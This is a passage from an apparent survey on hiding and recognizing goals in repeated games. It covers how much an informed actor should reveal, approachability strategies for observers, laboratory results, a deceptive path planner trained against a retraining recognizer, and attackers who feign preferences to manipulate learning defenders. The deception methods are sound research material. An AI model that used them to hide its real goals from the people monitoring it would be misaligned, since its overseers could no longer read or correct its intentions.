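The actor can also give away part of its secret and then hide the rest. Suppose its first move leaves the observer with belief *p*₁ with probability λ, and with belief *p*₂ otherwise. If the actor ignores its remaining information from then on, it earns

λ*u*(*p*₁) + (1 − λ)*u*(*p*₂)

per stage. It can't choose the two beliefs freely, because Bayes' rule requires them to average back to the prior: λ*p*₁ + (1 − λ)*p*₂ = *p*. On a graph of *u*, the actor's payoff is the height at *p* of a straight line between two points on the curve. The highest payoff it can reach in this way is the concave envelope of *u*, written cav *u*. This is the smallest concave function that never falls below *u*. It follows the curve over a hill and bridges a valley with a straight line.

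Aumann and Maschler proved that cav *u*(*p*) is the value per stage of a long contest, meaning the actor can guarantee that much and the observer can prevent the actor from getting more.

For the smuggler, *p*(1 − *p*) is concave, so its concave envelope is the curve itself. The smuggler should therefore give away nothing in a long contest.

Reversing the signs of both matrices reverses the advice. Suppose a driver has a permit for only one of two roads, and an inspector who doesn't know which one stands on one road each day. The driver loses 1 by meeting the inspector on the forbidden road. If the driver ignored the permit, they would lose 1/4 a day when either road is equally likely to be the permitted one, since *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). This curve is convex and equals 0 at both ends, so cav *u* is 0 everywhere. The driver achieves this by using the permitted road every day, and loses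 nothing even though the inspector soon learns which road it is.

In the third game, a raider's true goal is either A or B. Each night the raider prepares to attack one of them, and the guard protects A, protects B or patrols between them. If the guard protects the true goal, the raider gains nothing, and if the guard protects the other place, the raider gains 4, whichever attack they prepared. If the guard patrols, the raider gains 2 if they prepared to attack the true goal and loses 2 if they prepared to attack the other place.

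| | Guard protects B | Guard protects A | Guard patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, prepares for A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal A, prepares for B | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Goal B, prepares for A | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Goal B, prepares for B | 0 | 4 | 2 |

At even odds, the raider can earn 1 every night by choosing one preparation at the start, with a 3/4 chance of choosing the one that fits the true goal, and repeating it forever. Revealing the goal outright earns nothing after the first night, because the guard then protects the right place. Hiding it completely also earns nothing, because the guard patrols and the gains and losses cancel.

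If the guard sees preparations for A, its belief in A rises from 1/2 to 3/4 by Bayes' rule. The guard then expects to lose 3/4 × 4 = 3 by protecting B, 1/4 × 4 = 1 by protecting A, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by patrolling. Preparations for B lower the belief to 1/4, and the same calculation applies with the places swapped. In this game *u*(*p*) is the smallest of 4*p*, 4(1 − *p*) and |4*p* − 2|. It peaks at 1 when *p* is 1/4 or 3/4 and falls to 0 at *p* = 1/2. The raider's strategy moves the belief from 1/2 to one of the peaks.

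This step is called splitting, and it works for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior. To produce belief *p*ₛ with overall probability λₛ, an actor with goal *k* makes move *s* with probability

λₛ × *p*ₛ(*k*) / *p*(*k*)

If the prior for A is 0.6, for example, the raider should move the belief in A to 3/4 with probability 0.7 and to 1/4 with probability 0.3. A raider bound for A therefore prepares for A with probability 0.7 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.875, and a raider bound for B prepares for A with probability 0.7 × 0.25 / 0.4 ≈ 0.44. The actor in the route game splits a prior of 0.6 into beliefs of 1 and 0.5, keeping the observer's belief at 0.5 on the misleading road.

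### Why the actor can't earn more

Even a cleverer actor cannot profit every time by releasing information little by little. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian observer's belief today is the average of the beliefs it may hold tomorrow. The expected squares of all the changes in the belief in A therefore add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*), however long the contest lasts. With two goals, this bound is never more than 1/4.

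The actor uses up this allowance whenever its play depends on its goal, since Renault shows that the expected movement of the belief in one stage equals the amount of that dependence. In a long contest the belief must therefore stay almost still in nearly every stage, and in those stages the actor plays almost as if it had no secret. If the observer always plays the best strategy for the average game at its current belief, the actor earns at most about *u* of that belief. Since the beliefs average to *p*, the actor's average payoff per stage can't exceed cav *u*(*p*) by much.

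### Holding the actor to the limit without knowing its strategy

The observer in that proof updates its belief correctly, so it must know how often an actor with each goal would make each move. Real observers don't know this. Another strategy, based on David Blackwell's 1956 work on approachability, needs no belief about the actor. Blackwell asked which long-run averages a player can force when every stage produces several payoffs at once.

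The observer first sets a target for each goal, *t*(A) and *t*(B). These are the average losses per stage it is willing to accept if the goal turns out to be A or B. They must satisfy

*p* *t*(A) + (1 − *p*) *t*(B) = cav *u*(*p*)

*q* *t*(A) + (1 − *q*) *t*(B) ≥ cav *u*(*q*), for every *q* between 0 and 1

On the graph, the targets are the two ends of a line segment that touches the envelope at the prior and never passes below it.

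The observer then keeps two running averages of its losses, one calculated as if the goal were A and the other as if it were B. It can calculate both from the moves alone. While both are within their targets, it can make any move. Otherwise it takes the amounts by which they exceed the targets, scales them to add up to 1, and plays as though they were its belief *q*. Whatever the actor does next, the observer's expected loss, weighted by *q*, is at most *u*(*q*), and the targets weighted by *q* are at least *u*(*q*). So the averages drift back toward the targets.

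For the smuggler at even odds, both targets are 1/4, and the guard stands at A with probability equal to A's share of the total excess over the targets. Suppose that in 20 nights the smuggler has visited A 8 times when it was unguarded and B 6 times when it was unguarded. The averages are 0.40 and 0.30, which exceed the targets by 0.15 and 0.05, so tonight the guard stands at A with probability 0.15/0.20 = 3/4.

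A guard who ignores the footprints and tosses a coin every night loses 0.5 a night to an honest smuggler. Using the running averages eventually cuts that loss to 0.25, but slowly. Blackwell's bound on the expected distance from the targets after *n* stages is 2*M*/√*n*, where *M* is 1 in the smuggler's game, so the expected distance is at most 0.2 after 100 nights and 0.02 after 10,000.

The footprints show the guard exactly where the smuggler went. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) extends the method to an observer that receives only signals about the actor's moves. Hiding becomes easier, because the actor can behave differently for its two goals as long as the signals don't reveal the difference. Without footprints, the honest smuggler would reveal nothing and could earn 0.5 every night. Imperfect signals also slow the observer down. According to Renault,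 the error can shrink as slowly as 1/*n*^(1/3) instead of 1/√*n*.

### When the contest is short

In a contest of fixed length, the actor can use its secret at the end, when the observer has no time left to profit from learning it. The value of an *n*-stage contest therefore starts above cav *u*, never rises as *n* grows, and obeys

value ≤ cav *u*(*p*) + *M* Σ √(*p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*))) / √*n*

where the sum runs over the goals and *M* is now the largest gain or loss in the matrices. For the smuggler at even odds, the correction is 1/√*n*.

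No general bound can shrink faster than 1/√*n*. In one of Renault's examples, cav *u* is 0 for every prior, but at even odds the value per stage of an *n*-stage contest approaches 0.4/√*n*. The actor's total gain is then about 4 over 100 stages and 40 over 10,000, even though its gain per stage shrinks toward 0. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) studies games where the total gain stays bounded. In the raider's game at even odds, the value is 2 for a single night and exactly 1 for any longer contest, so the correction disappears after one stage.

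The smuggler's game falls between these two. When it lasts two nights, the guard's best strategy is to choose a warehouse by coin toss on the first night and, on the second, to stand with probability 3/4 at the one the smuggler just visited. If the goods are in A, a smuggler who visits A twice earns an average of 0.5 on the first night and 0.25 on the second. One who visits B and then A earns 0 and then 0.75. Either way the total is 0.75, and the same is true if the goods are in B.

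This guard starts with an allowance of 0.75 for each possible goal. A first visit to A uses up 0.5 of the allowance for A, which leaves 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Bernard De Meyer generalized this use of allowances in what he called the dual game. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) explains that he needed the dual game because the usual stage-by-stage recursion on beliefs yields a strategy only for the side that has the secret.

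Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had people play all three kinds of game in a laboratory. In the smuggler's game, 33 pairs played contests of one to five stages, four times each. The payoffs in the experiment were ten times the smuggler's, so the table divides them by ten.

| Stages | Honest throughout | Hides until the last stage | Best possible | Informed participants |
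|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.321 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.265 |

The second and third columns are for an observer that responds as well as possible. With four or more stages, the best strategy reveals a very small amount about the goal before the last stage, so it does slightly better than hiding the goal until then.

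The participants gave away far too much. In the five-stage contests, they should have made the honest move about half the time until the last stage, but they made it 58% of the time in the first stage, 71% in the second, 74% in the third and 85% in the fourth. They still earned more than a control group that didn't know the goal, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.29. Their opponents didn't take full advantage of the honest moves. After seeing mostly honest moves, the opponents earned 0.78 per stage, when they would have earned 1 if they had been certain of the goal.

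People were much better at using information than at hiding it. When the right strategy was to reveal everything, they made the honest move at least 94% of the time at every stage. In a game equivalent to the raider's, they made it between 65% and 89% of the time before the last stage of contests with three or more stages, close to the theoretical optimum of 75%. The published version, *Using or hiding private information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2013), makes a weaker claim about the payoffs, reporting that they did not always match the predicted values.

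### What the prior is worth

With two targets, the value of the contest is a concave function of the prior *p*. For any fixed observer strategy, the most an actor can earn depends on its goal but not on *p*, so the expected payoff is a straight line in *p*. The observer picks the strategy whose line is lowest at the prior, and the minimum of many straight lines is always concave. In the guarding and route games of the last two sections, the payoffs are the observer's gains and the informed side minimizes, so the value is convex.

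The route game on the map with the crossing X shows this. If the prior *p* for A is at least 0.5, the observer gains 3 + *p* on average, and if it is lower, the observer gains 4 − *p*. This average is lowest, at 3.5, when the actor picks its goal by tossing a coin, and highest, at 4, when the observer knows from the start whether the actor is going to A or B.

If the actor can choose its goal, the observer faces a worst-case mix of goals. This is the mix at which the curve is lowest if the actor minimizes, or highest if it maximizes. In the smuggler example, the worst mix for the guard is 50:50. The line of targets is flat at that prior, so the guard loses at most about 0.25 a night in the long run, whichever warehouse holds the goods and however the smuggler chose it.

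A guard that trusts a different prior gives up this protection. If the guard believes the goods are in A with probability 0.8, its targets are 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B, which average to 0.16, better than 0.25 if the prior is right. But a smuggler who knows the guard's prior and can choose where to hide the goods will put them in B every time and earn up to 0.64.

The envelope never rises above the highest point of *u*, so an actor that chooses its own mix of goals can do as well as possible in a long contest without revealing anything. The raider at even odds must reveal part of the secret to earn 1 per night. A raider who chooses the odds can also earn 1 by picking A three times in four and preparing for A every night, whatever the goal is.

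Like a deceptive route planner, the actor has to know the prior to work out how much of its goal to give away. Renault cites an example by Sorin and Zamir in which only the observer knows which of two priors applies. The long contest then has no value, because the highest payoff the actor can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff the observer can hold it to.

### Journeys are not repeated games

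The smuggler can visit either warehouse tonight regardless of where they went last night, but an actor on a map has to walk back after moving toward the false goal, because each step changes its distance to every place. The last steps of any route also reveal the goal, so the actor can't get the payoff *u* from ignoring the secret. The theory's choice between hiding and revealing therefore becomes a choice of how long to delay revealing the goal.

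A journey is also often too short for the long-run value to be a useful guide. With ten steps, two equally likely goals and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound allows the value to exceed cav *u* by as much as 0.32, which is more than the value of the smuggler's game. And one step of a journey can matter much more than another, whereas the theory averages over many stages with identical stakes.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) relaxes this last condition by replacing the long-run average with other payoff rules under which no finite number of stages can affect the result. The informed side can still guarantee cav *u*, but the game may have no value, because the other side can't always keep it from getting more. This doesn't help much with a journey, where the payoff depends entirely on a finite number of steps.

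The least realistic assumption may be that the observer does not know its own losses. A guard who took stock every morning would learn where the goods were as soon as any went missing, and the smuggler's coin toss would stop working after the first success. The theory fits better when the damage is discovered much later, as it can be with espionage.

### When moves change the situation

In *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information* (2004), Vieille, Solan and Rosenberg study stochastic games in which one side has private information about the payoffs and only one side controls how the state, such as the actor's position, changes. If the informed side controls the state, the game has a value. If the uninformed side does, the most that each side can guarantee is still well defined, but the two amounts may differ.

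Recognition on a map is of the first kind as long as only the actor moves. A patrol whose position determines the stakes is of the second kind. Neither result applies when both sides move and both positions matter, as in a pursuit. Renault later extended the first result to a much larger class of games in which the informed side controls the state, but that class still excludes pursuit.

These results concern observers that can remember the past. A repeated game is a map with only one position, so a position-only strategy, like the one in Ang and colleagues' linear program, would make the guard use the same probabilities every night and lose 0.5 to the smuggler instead of 0.25. Position-only strategies are therefore not good enough for every game with a secret goal. They may still be good enough in Ang and colleagues' own game, where the observer's payoff for guarding the right goal is the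 same whatever the actor does in that step.

Computing the strategies is harder than proving that a value exists. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) gives a dynamic program for games in which one player knows everything the other knows and more. The program computes an equilibrium strategy for the better-informed player, who in plan recognition is the actor.

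Even a small change to the smuggler's game can make its value hard to find. Suppose the goods stay where they are each night with probability *a* and otherwise move to the other warehouse, and only the smuggler sees them move. At *a* = 1/2, where the goods were last night gives no clue to where they are now, so an honest smuggler earns 0.5 forever. For *a* between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is *a*/(4*a* − 1), which falls to 0.4 at *a* = 2/3. It falls because old footprints become better evidence as the goods move less often. A more complicated formula is known for *a* up to about 0.719. Renault's survey leaves the value at *a* = 0.9 open.

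## What happens when the two sides meet repeatedly and learn?

The smuggler and the guard met many times, and the hidden goal stayed the same. Other actors have a new goal each time, and the observer often learns afterwards what it was. The observer can use these past cases to improve its method, and an actor who knows this can choose a route partly for what the observer will learn from it.

### A recognizer that retrains after every journey

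*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* puts a deceptive route planner in this position. An actor crosses a grid to one of five candidate goals 400 times in a row. Each journey goes as follows:

1. The actor walks to its goal. The observer sees only the first part of the route, between 40% and 60% of it.
2. The observer gives each of the five goals a probability.
3. Afterwards, the actor learns these probabilities, and the observer learns the whole route and the true goal.
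4. Both adjust their methods before the next journey.

The observer is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Its only input is the actor's coordinates. The researchers first train it on shortest routes, cut off at random points so that it learns to guess early. After each journey, the observer makes one small correction based on the route it has just seen.

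The actor is also a neural network. It starts by imitating about 10,000 routes from an older deceptive planner called the Ambiguity Model. It earns 100 points for arriving, pays 1 point per straight step and √2 per diagonal one, and receives a bonus of

(1 − P(true goal)) × *r*

where P is the observer's probability and *r* is the reward for reaching the goal. If *r* is the 100 points for arriving, lowering the observer's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 is worth 70 points, or 70 extra steps. A further term rewards the actor for keeping the observer's five probabilities close to equal.

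An actor that only learns from this score after each journey is always one step behind, because it adapts to an observer that has since retrained. In the proposed method, DeMP, the actor therefore adjusts after every journey, and after every second journey it also adjusts the starting point for its next round of adjustments. The aim is a starting point from which it can quickly find a deceptive route, whatever the observer has just learned.

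The researchers compared DeMP with an honest actor, the Ambiguity Model, a related planner called DEAM, and a "naive" actor that adjusts only after each journey. They used grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 cells and repeated each 400-journey run 100 times. DeMP kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout, while the other methods became steadily less deceptive. The Ambiguity Model did well at first because the observer had seen only shortest routes, but it took much the same path each time and the observer learned it. By the last journey, the observer recognized the other actors' goals early in the route. DeMP's routes were slightly longer.

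In a second test, a pirate chased the actor by heading for the goal the observer thought most likely. The researchers froze both sides after 50, 200 and 400 journeys and ran 100 trials for each configuration. The pirate caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience, but it caught the DeMP actor least often, and that actor's capture rate rose most slowly.

The reason DeMP works is less clear. The paper proves that the ideal version of its slow adjustment includes a term for how the actor's route will change the observer's next correction, so the actor anticipates the observer's learning. But the program used in the experiments omits such second-order terms to save computation. A simpler explanation is that DeMP keeps changing its routes. Over a run, they spread into several distinct groups, while the naive actor's stayed close together. An observer that makes one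 small correction per journey may never catch up with these changes.

The experiments also make things easy for the actor. The observer shares its probabilities with the actor, which few real guards would do, and nobody tested an observer that retrained more intensively or on all its past cases. The appendix is also unclear about whether the goal changes between journeys. According to one sentence, the goal is drawn anew for each journey, but another describes a start and goal chosen at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 journeys, the observer could learn to name it without looking at the route.

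### A guarantee that needs no model of the actor

Unlike retraining, a much simpler rule known as Hedge or multiplicative weights protects the observer against an actor that changes its habits. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) traces the rule to Freund and Schapire, who generalized an earlier voting method by Littlestone and Warmuth.

The observer lists *N* strategies and gives each a weight of 1. Before each encounter it picks a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Afterwards it works out what every strategy on the list would have earned, and multiplies each weight by exp(η × payoff), where η sets how fast it learns. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *T* encounters, the right choice of η guarantees

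average payoff ≥ value of the game − √(ln *N* / (2*T*))

The proof follows the sum of the weights. Let *G* be the total payoff of the strategy that would have done best, and *H* the observer's own expected total. The sum starts at *N* and ends at no less than exp(η*G*), the best strategy's own weight. In each encounter it grows by a factor of at most exp(η × expected payoff + η²/8). So exp(η*G*) is at most *N* exp(η*H* + η²*T*/8), and taking logarithms gives

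*G* − *H* ≤ ln *N* / η + η*T*/8

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *N* / 2). The gap between the observer's payoff and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight is the observer's regret. That strategy earns at least as much as any mixture, including the equilibrium one, so *G*/*T* is at least the value of the game.

The two-goal map from the stopping game has exactly five sensible strategies. The table shows what each would have earned against an actor heading for *d*₁, when the chance of protecting the goal in time is a quarter of the remaining distance.

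| Observer's strategy | Actor took the short route | Actor took the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Guess *d*₁ at the start | 3/4 | 1 |
| Guess *d*₂ at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Commit at the first crossing, choosing *d*₁ at P | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Commit at the first crossing, choosing *d*₂ at P | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait until certain | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With *N* = 5 and *T* = 1,000, the error is √(1.609/2,000) ≈ 0.028. The value of this game is 5/12, so the observer earns at least 0.388 on average, compared with 0.375 for always guessing at the start and 0.25 for always waiting. The observer doesn't need to know how often the actor takes each route or even has each goal. The best η is about 0.11, so a strategy that is 10 points ahead of another is about three times as likely to be chosen.

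The error shrinks slowly with the number of encounters, from 0.28 after 10, which makes the guarantee almost worthless, to 0.09 after 100. The error also grows very slowly with the number of strategies. An observer choosing among the 458,330 prefix cuts of the five-crossing example, with a fixed choice of goal for each, would have an error of only 0.08 after 1,000 encounters, though it would have to update one weight per cut after every encounter. The strategies can also include a neural recognizer that retrains between encounters, since the proof uses only the payoff each strategy would have earned.

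To work out those payoffs, the observer must see the actor's whole route afterwards, including the part after the observer committed, and be able to calculate what each strategy would have earned on that route. A guard who finds out only whether its own choice worked has to use a different rule, such as EXP3. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7*TN* ln *N*) for EXP3. For five strategies and 1,000 encounters, that allows an error of 0.24 per encounter, more than eight times the earlier figure. The guarantee falls to 0.18, less than the guard could secure by always waiting.

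### What an actor gains by knowing the learning rule

Fictitious play solves the stopping game, but an observer who uses it live is predictable. Hedge chooses at random, so an actor who knows the rule can calculate the probabilities but not the choice. The probabilities are still useful to the actor. At the first encounter on the two-goal map, all five weights are equal and the observer guesses at the start 40% of the time. The actor takes a long route, and the observer expects 0.35 instead of 0.417. As the actor repeats long routes, the observer guesses early more often. Once it guesses early more than two-thirds of the time, the actor switches to short routes.

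Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that an actor can collect about as much in this way as the regret bound allows. They study a family of learning rules that includes Hedge and find two sources of gain. If the observer's list contains strategies that do badly against the actor's equilibrium mixture, the actor can play that mixture and profit while the observer learns to avoid them. This gain is proportional to 1/η, since a slow learner takes longer to do so. If every strategy does equally well against the mixture, as on the two-goal map, the actor has to alternate, and its gain is proportional to η*T* because a fast learner swings more widely. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating works with high probability in randomly generated games.

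An observer that sets η in proportion to 1/√*T* balances the two, and the actor's total gain then grows like √*T*. The gain per encounter still shrinks to zero, so the guarantee holds, but the error term is a loss that a well-informed actor can actually inflict on the observer.

### How would the actor have reacted?

Hedge's regret compares the observer's performance with that of each fixed strategy on the routes the actor actually took. It doesn't account for the different routes the actor might have taken if the observer had used another strategy.

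Suppose an actor on the two-goal map takes short routes until it sees the observer guess at the start, then becomes wary and plays its equilibrium mixture forever. An observer that always waits earns 1/2 per encounter, because it never alarms the actor. An observer using Hedge starts by guessing 40% of the time, so its chance of getting through five encounters without alarming the actor is only about 8%. Once the actor is wary, all five strategies earn 5/12 on average. Against the actor's recorded play, no other strategy would have done better, so the observer's regret is close to zero. Yet it earns 1/12 less per encounter than it would have by always waiting, a loss of about 83 points over 1,000 encounters.

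Arora and colleagues call the second comparison policy regret. It compares what the observer earned with what it would have earned by using one fixed strategy from the start, with the actor reacting to that strategy. They prove that no learning rule can keep policy regret low against every actor. The proof uses an actor that reacts only to the observer's first move. After one particular first move, the observer loses 1 in every later encounter whatever it does, and after any other it loses nothing. Any rule that has some chance of making that first move loses in proportion to *T*, while its ordinary regret is zero.

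They also describe an opponent that copies the learner's calculations. If it gives each option a loss equal to EXP3's probability of choosing it next, EXP3 drifts toward choosing uniformly at random and its losses grow in proportion to *T*. Choosing any single option throughout would have led to far smaller losses.

The result is less worrying in a zero-sum game, where the observer still gets at least the value of the game minus the Hedge error, however the actor reacts. But it can miss the extra it might have gained from an actor with exploitable habits.

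If the actor remembers only the observer's last *m* moves, the observer can do something about this. Arora and colleagues have it choose a strategy, keep it for a block of τ encounters, and then update on the average payoff of the block. The actor's reaction to the previous strategy affects only the first *m* encounters of each block. The observer can learn only from the payoffs it actually received, because nothing on the record shows how the actor would have reacted to another strategy. Their bound on total policy regret is

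τ*R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ

where *R* is the ordinary regret of the rule being used. With EXP3, five strategies and an actor that remembers one move, the bound per encounter is about 0.73 after 1,000 encounters, too weak to be of any use. It takes a million encounters, in blocks of about 40, to bring it down to 0.07.

### Pretending to want something else

In a zero-sum game, the observer knows the actor's payoffs because they are its own with the sign reversed. When the game is not zero-sum, the observer can often do better than its guaranteed value, but only if it finds out what the actor wants, and it usually learns this from the actor's choices.

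Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two places, A and B. The guard loses 1 if the actor succeeds at either place. The actor gains 3 by succeeding at A and 1 by succeeding at B, and knows how often the guard covers each. If the guard knows these payoffs, it covers A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. The actor then expects to gain 3/4 on average at either place, and the guard can make it choose A by covering A very slightly less. The guard then loses about 1/4 on average.

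Now suppose the guard has to learn the payoffs by trying different mixtures and watching how the actor responds. The actor behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1. The guard concludes that the two places are equally attractive and covers each place half of the time. The actor goes to A and earns 3/2, twice as much as before, and the guard's loss also doubles, to 1/2. The guard cannot distinguish this actor from one that really values A at 1.

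Gan and colleagues prove that the pattern is general in security games of this kind. It is always optimal for the actor to imitate a type that leads the guard to play its maxmin strategy, which secures the guard's guaranteed value. Usually this means pretending that the game is zero-sum. The guard can calculate its maxmin strategy without knowing anything about the actor, so it gains nothing by learning, though it still gets at least its guaranteed value.

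The guard can remove the incentive to pretend by not always playing the best strategy against the type the actor appears to be. If the guard covers B slightly less than half the time when it concludes that the actor finds the places equally attractive, an actor keeping up the pretense has to go to B. The actor then gets about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would get by being truthful.

The companion paper *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works out this idea for a wider class of games. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher picks one to raid. The poacher is one of two equally likely types, depending on black-market prices. Type A gains 3 from an unpatrolled area 1 and 1/3 from an unpatrolled area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if they meet the ranger. The ranger gains 1 by catching a poacher in area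 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 by missing one.

The ranger's best patrol against type A covers area 1 three-quarters of the time, which holds the poacher to 0 and earns the ranger 1/2. The best patrol against type B covers each area half the time and earns the ranger 0. A type A poacher that imitates type B earns 1 instead of 0, and the ranger then earns nothing from either type. To prevent this, the ranger keeps both patrols but adjusts the second slightly so that type B prefers area 2. Imitating type B now means raiding area 2, which would give type A −1/3, so type A has no reason to lie.

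| | Ranger's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Poachers behave truthfully | 0.25 |
| Type A imitates type B, and the ranger doesn't expect it | 0 |
| Ranger uses the adjusted policy | 0.2475 |

The ranger commits to a menu with one response for each type the poacher might appear to be. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal menu is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A linear program can find the best menu efficiently if the ranger may also randomize among the entries for each type and requires the menu to make honesty optimal for every type.

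In theory, the loss from ignoring imitation can be unlimited. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that expects imitation earns 0.5, while one that ignores it can earn arbitrarily little. In randomly generated games, though, leaders that trusted a deceitful opponent usually earned almost as much as they would have against a truthful one, because lies sometimes help both sides. The loss grew with the number of possible types.

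The first paper's simulations explain part of the difference. With 100 randomly drawn types, 50 places and 10 guards, ignoring deception hurt the guard little. When the researchers added the zero-sum type, ignoring it hurt the guard much more, because every other type now had a useful lie available. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything the guard would have earned from a truthful actor. The simulations that include the zero-sum type are probably the better guide for security, since a real adversary can easily claim to be the guard's exact opposite.

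Both papers assume that the actor keeps up its pretense after the guard has finished learning. An actor that dropped the pretense and made its true best choice might do better, though the guard would then notice the change.

### Steering a learner and limiting the lies

Hedge also loses some of its protection when the game isn't zero-sum. According to *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), an actor facing any learner with vanishing regret can earn close to what it would get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. If the payoffs always sum to the same total, it can't do better in the long run. In some other games, it can earn more in every encounter by steering the weights of a learner like Hedge. A learner that has no regret even about replacing every use of one strategy with another prevents this. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating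 the behavior of other learners* (2024) proves that finding the actor's best plan is computationally hard in general, but the proof concerns the difference between total payoffs of *T* and *T* − 1, so a nearly optimal plan may be easy to find.

Many learning methods assume the actor is honest. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), for example, the observer starts without knowing the types or how common they are, but each type always gives its true best response. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that an observer can still gain on average by learning from a fully strategic opponent.

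In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) ask how the observer's loss depends on how much the actor can lie. In a simple case of their game, two parties share a job whose size only the actor knows. The observer contributes a fifth of its estimate of the size, and the actor then chooses its own contribution. Each party's loss is the square of the part left undone, plus an amount that rises with the square of its own contribution. The observer's loss also includes the square of the actor's contribution.

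If the job has size 1 and the observer knows this, the observer contributes 0.2 and the actor 0.4, at a cost of 0.40 to the observer and 0.32 to the actor. The actor would like the observer to think the job is bigger. If the actor contributes 0.46 every time, as it would for a job of size 1.15, the observer's estimate settles at 1.15 and its contribution rises to 0.23. The actor's cost falls to 0.308 and the observer's rises to 0.414. The observer can't correct the mistake by collecting more data, because the data are exactly what the larger job would produce.

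Güçlü and colleagues give the actor a budget *C* for the total squared distance between its actions and its best immediate responses. They prove that the observer's regret must grow at least in proportion to

max{log *T*, min{*C*, *T*}}

and they give a simple learning rule that achieves this rate. An actor that doesn't manipulate costs the observer only log *T* in total, so the loss per encounter soon becomes negligible. The actor in the example uses up about 0.011 of its budget each time. If its budget grows in proportion to *T*, it can keep this up forever, and the observer's loss per encounter never disappears.

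More manipulation can help the observer. Güçlü and colleagues construct a case in which the learning rule itself skews the observer's estimates, and the actor's manipulation happens to push them back toward the truth. The observer's regret falls as the actor's manipulation budget grows from zero, then rises again once the budget is large enough to push the estimates too far.

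## Which guarantees survive, and on what do they depend?

The learning observers of the last section could repeatedly misjudge the actor's goal and still earn almost the value of the game, because guaranteeing a minimum payoff doesn't require identifying the goal. An observer might also guarantee that it will name the goal correctly, give calibrated probabilities for the candidate goals, or name the goal by a deadline. An actor that optimizes against the observer can weaken or even eliminate these three guarantees, but it can't push the average payoff below the guaranteed value.

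### Naming the goal

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely. Let P(*o* | A) be the probability that an actor bound for A produces the observations *o*, and P(*o* | B) the same for an actor bound for B. After seeing *o*, the observer guesses A with probability *r*(*o*) and B otherwise. Its chance of being right is

½ Σ *r*(*o*) P(*o* | A) + ½ Σ (1 − *r*(*o*)) P(*o* | B) = ½ + ½ Σ *r*(*o*) [P(*o* | A) − P(*o* | B)]

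The observer does best by guessing A whenever the bracket is positive and B otherwise. The sum then collects all the positive differences, and this total is the total variation distance, TV, between the two actors' observed behavior. The best possible chance is therefore

½ + TV/2

If an actor bound for A first moves east 80% of the time and an actor bound for B does so 30% of the time, TV is 0.5, and no method can correctly identify the goal from that move more than 75% of the time. If both actors behave alike, as on the walk north up the street grid, TV is 0 and the observer can do no better than chance. Better algorithms and more data don't help, because the limit applies even to an observer that knows both probabilities exactly.

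When the goals are not equally likely, the observer's best chance of naming the right one is the sum, over all observations *o*, of the larger of *p* P(*o* | A) and (1 − *p*) P(*o* | B), where *p* is the prior for A. The observations can then be useless even if the two actors behave differently. On the map with the crossing X, the prior for A is 0.6, and an actor bound for A takes the direct road one time in three. The observer sees this on 20% of journeys and is then certain of the goal. On the other 80%, the odds are even and it is right half the time. Overall it is right 60% of the time, the same as if it always guessed A without looking.

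If an actor behaves identically whichever of *k* equally likely goals it has, an observer can identify the true goal with probability at most 1/*k*. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how an actor can enforce this limit even against an observer that reruns the actor's planner for every candidate goal. The actor picks one of the *k* goals at random and runs the planner as though this decoy were the true goal. The observer can identify the decoy, but the decoy is the true goal with probability only 1/*k*. The book requires the goals to be independent. They must also be equally likely, because an observer with a prior of 0.6 for one goal can name that goal and be right 60% of the time.

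### Naming it in time

Routes to different places must separate eventually, so TV rises to 1 by the time the actor arrives. The guarantee an observer can give by a deadline depends on how long the actor can delay this separation, and a limit on the actor's resources helps the observer by restricting the delay. Bernardini and colleagues, whose observer decides when to commit, assume that the actor has a budget and considers only routes within it.

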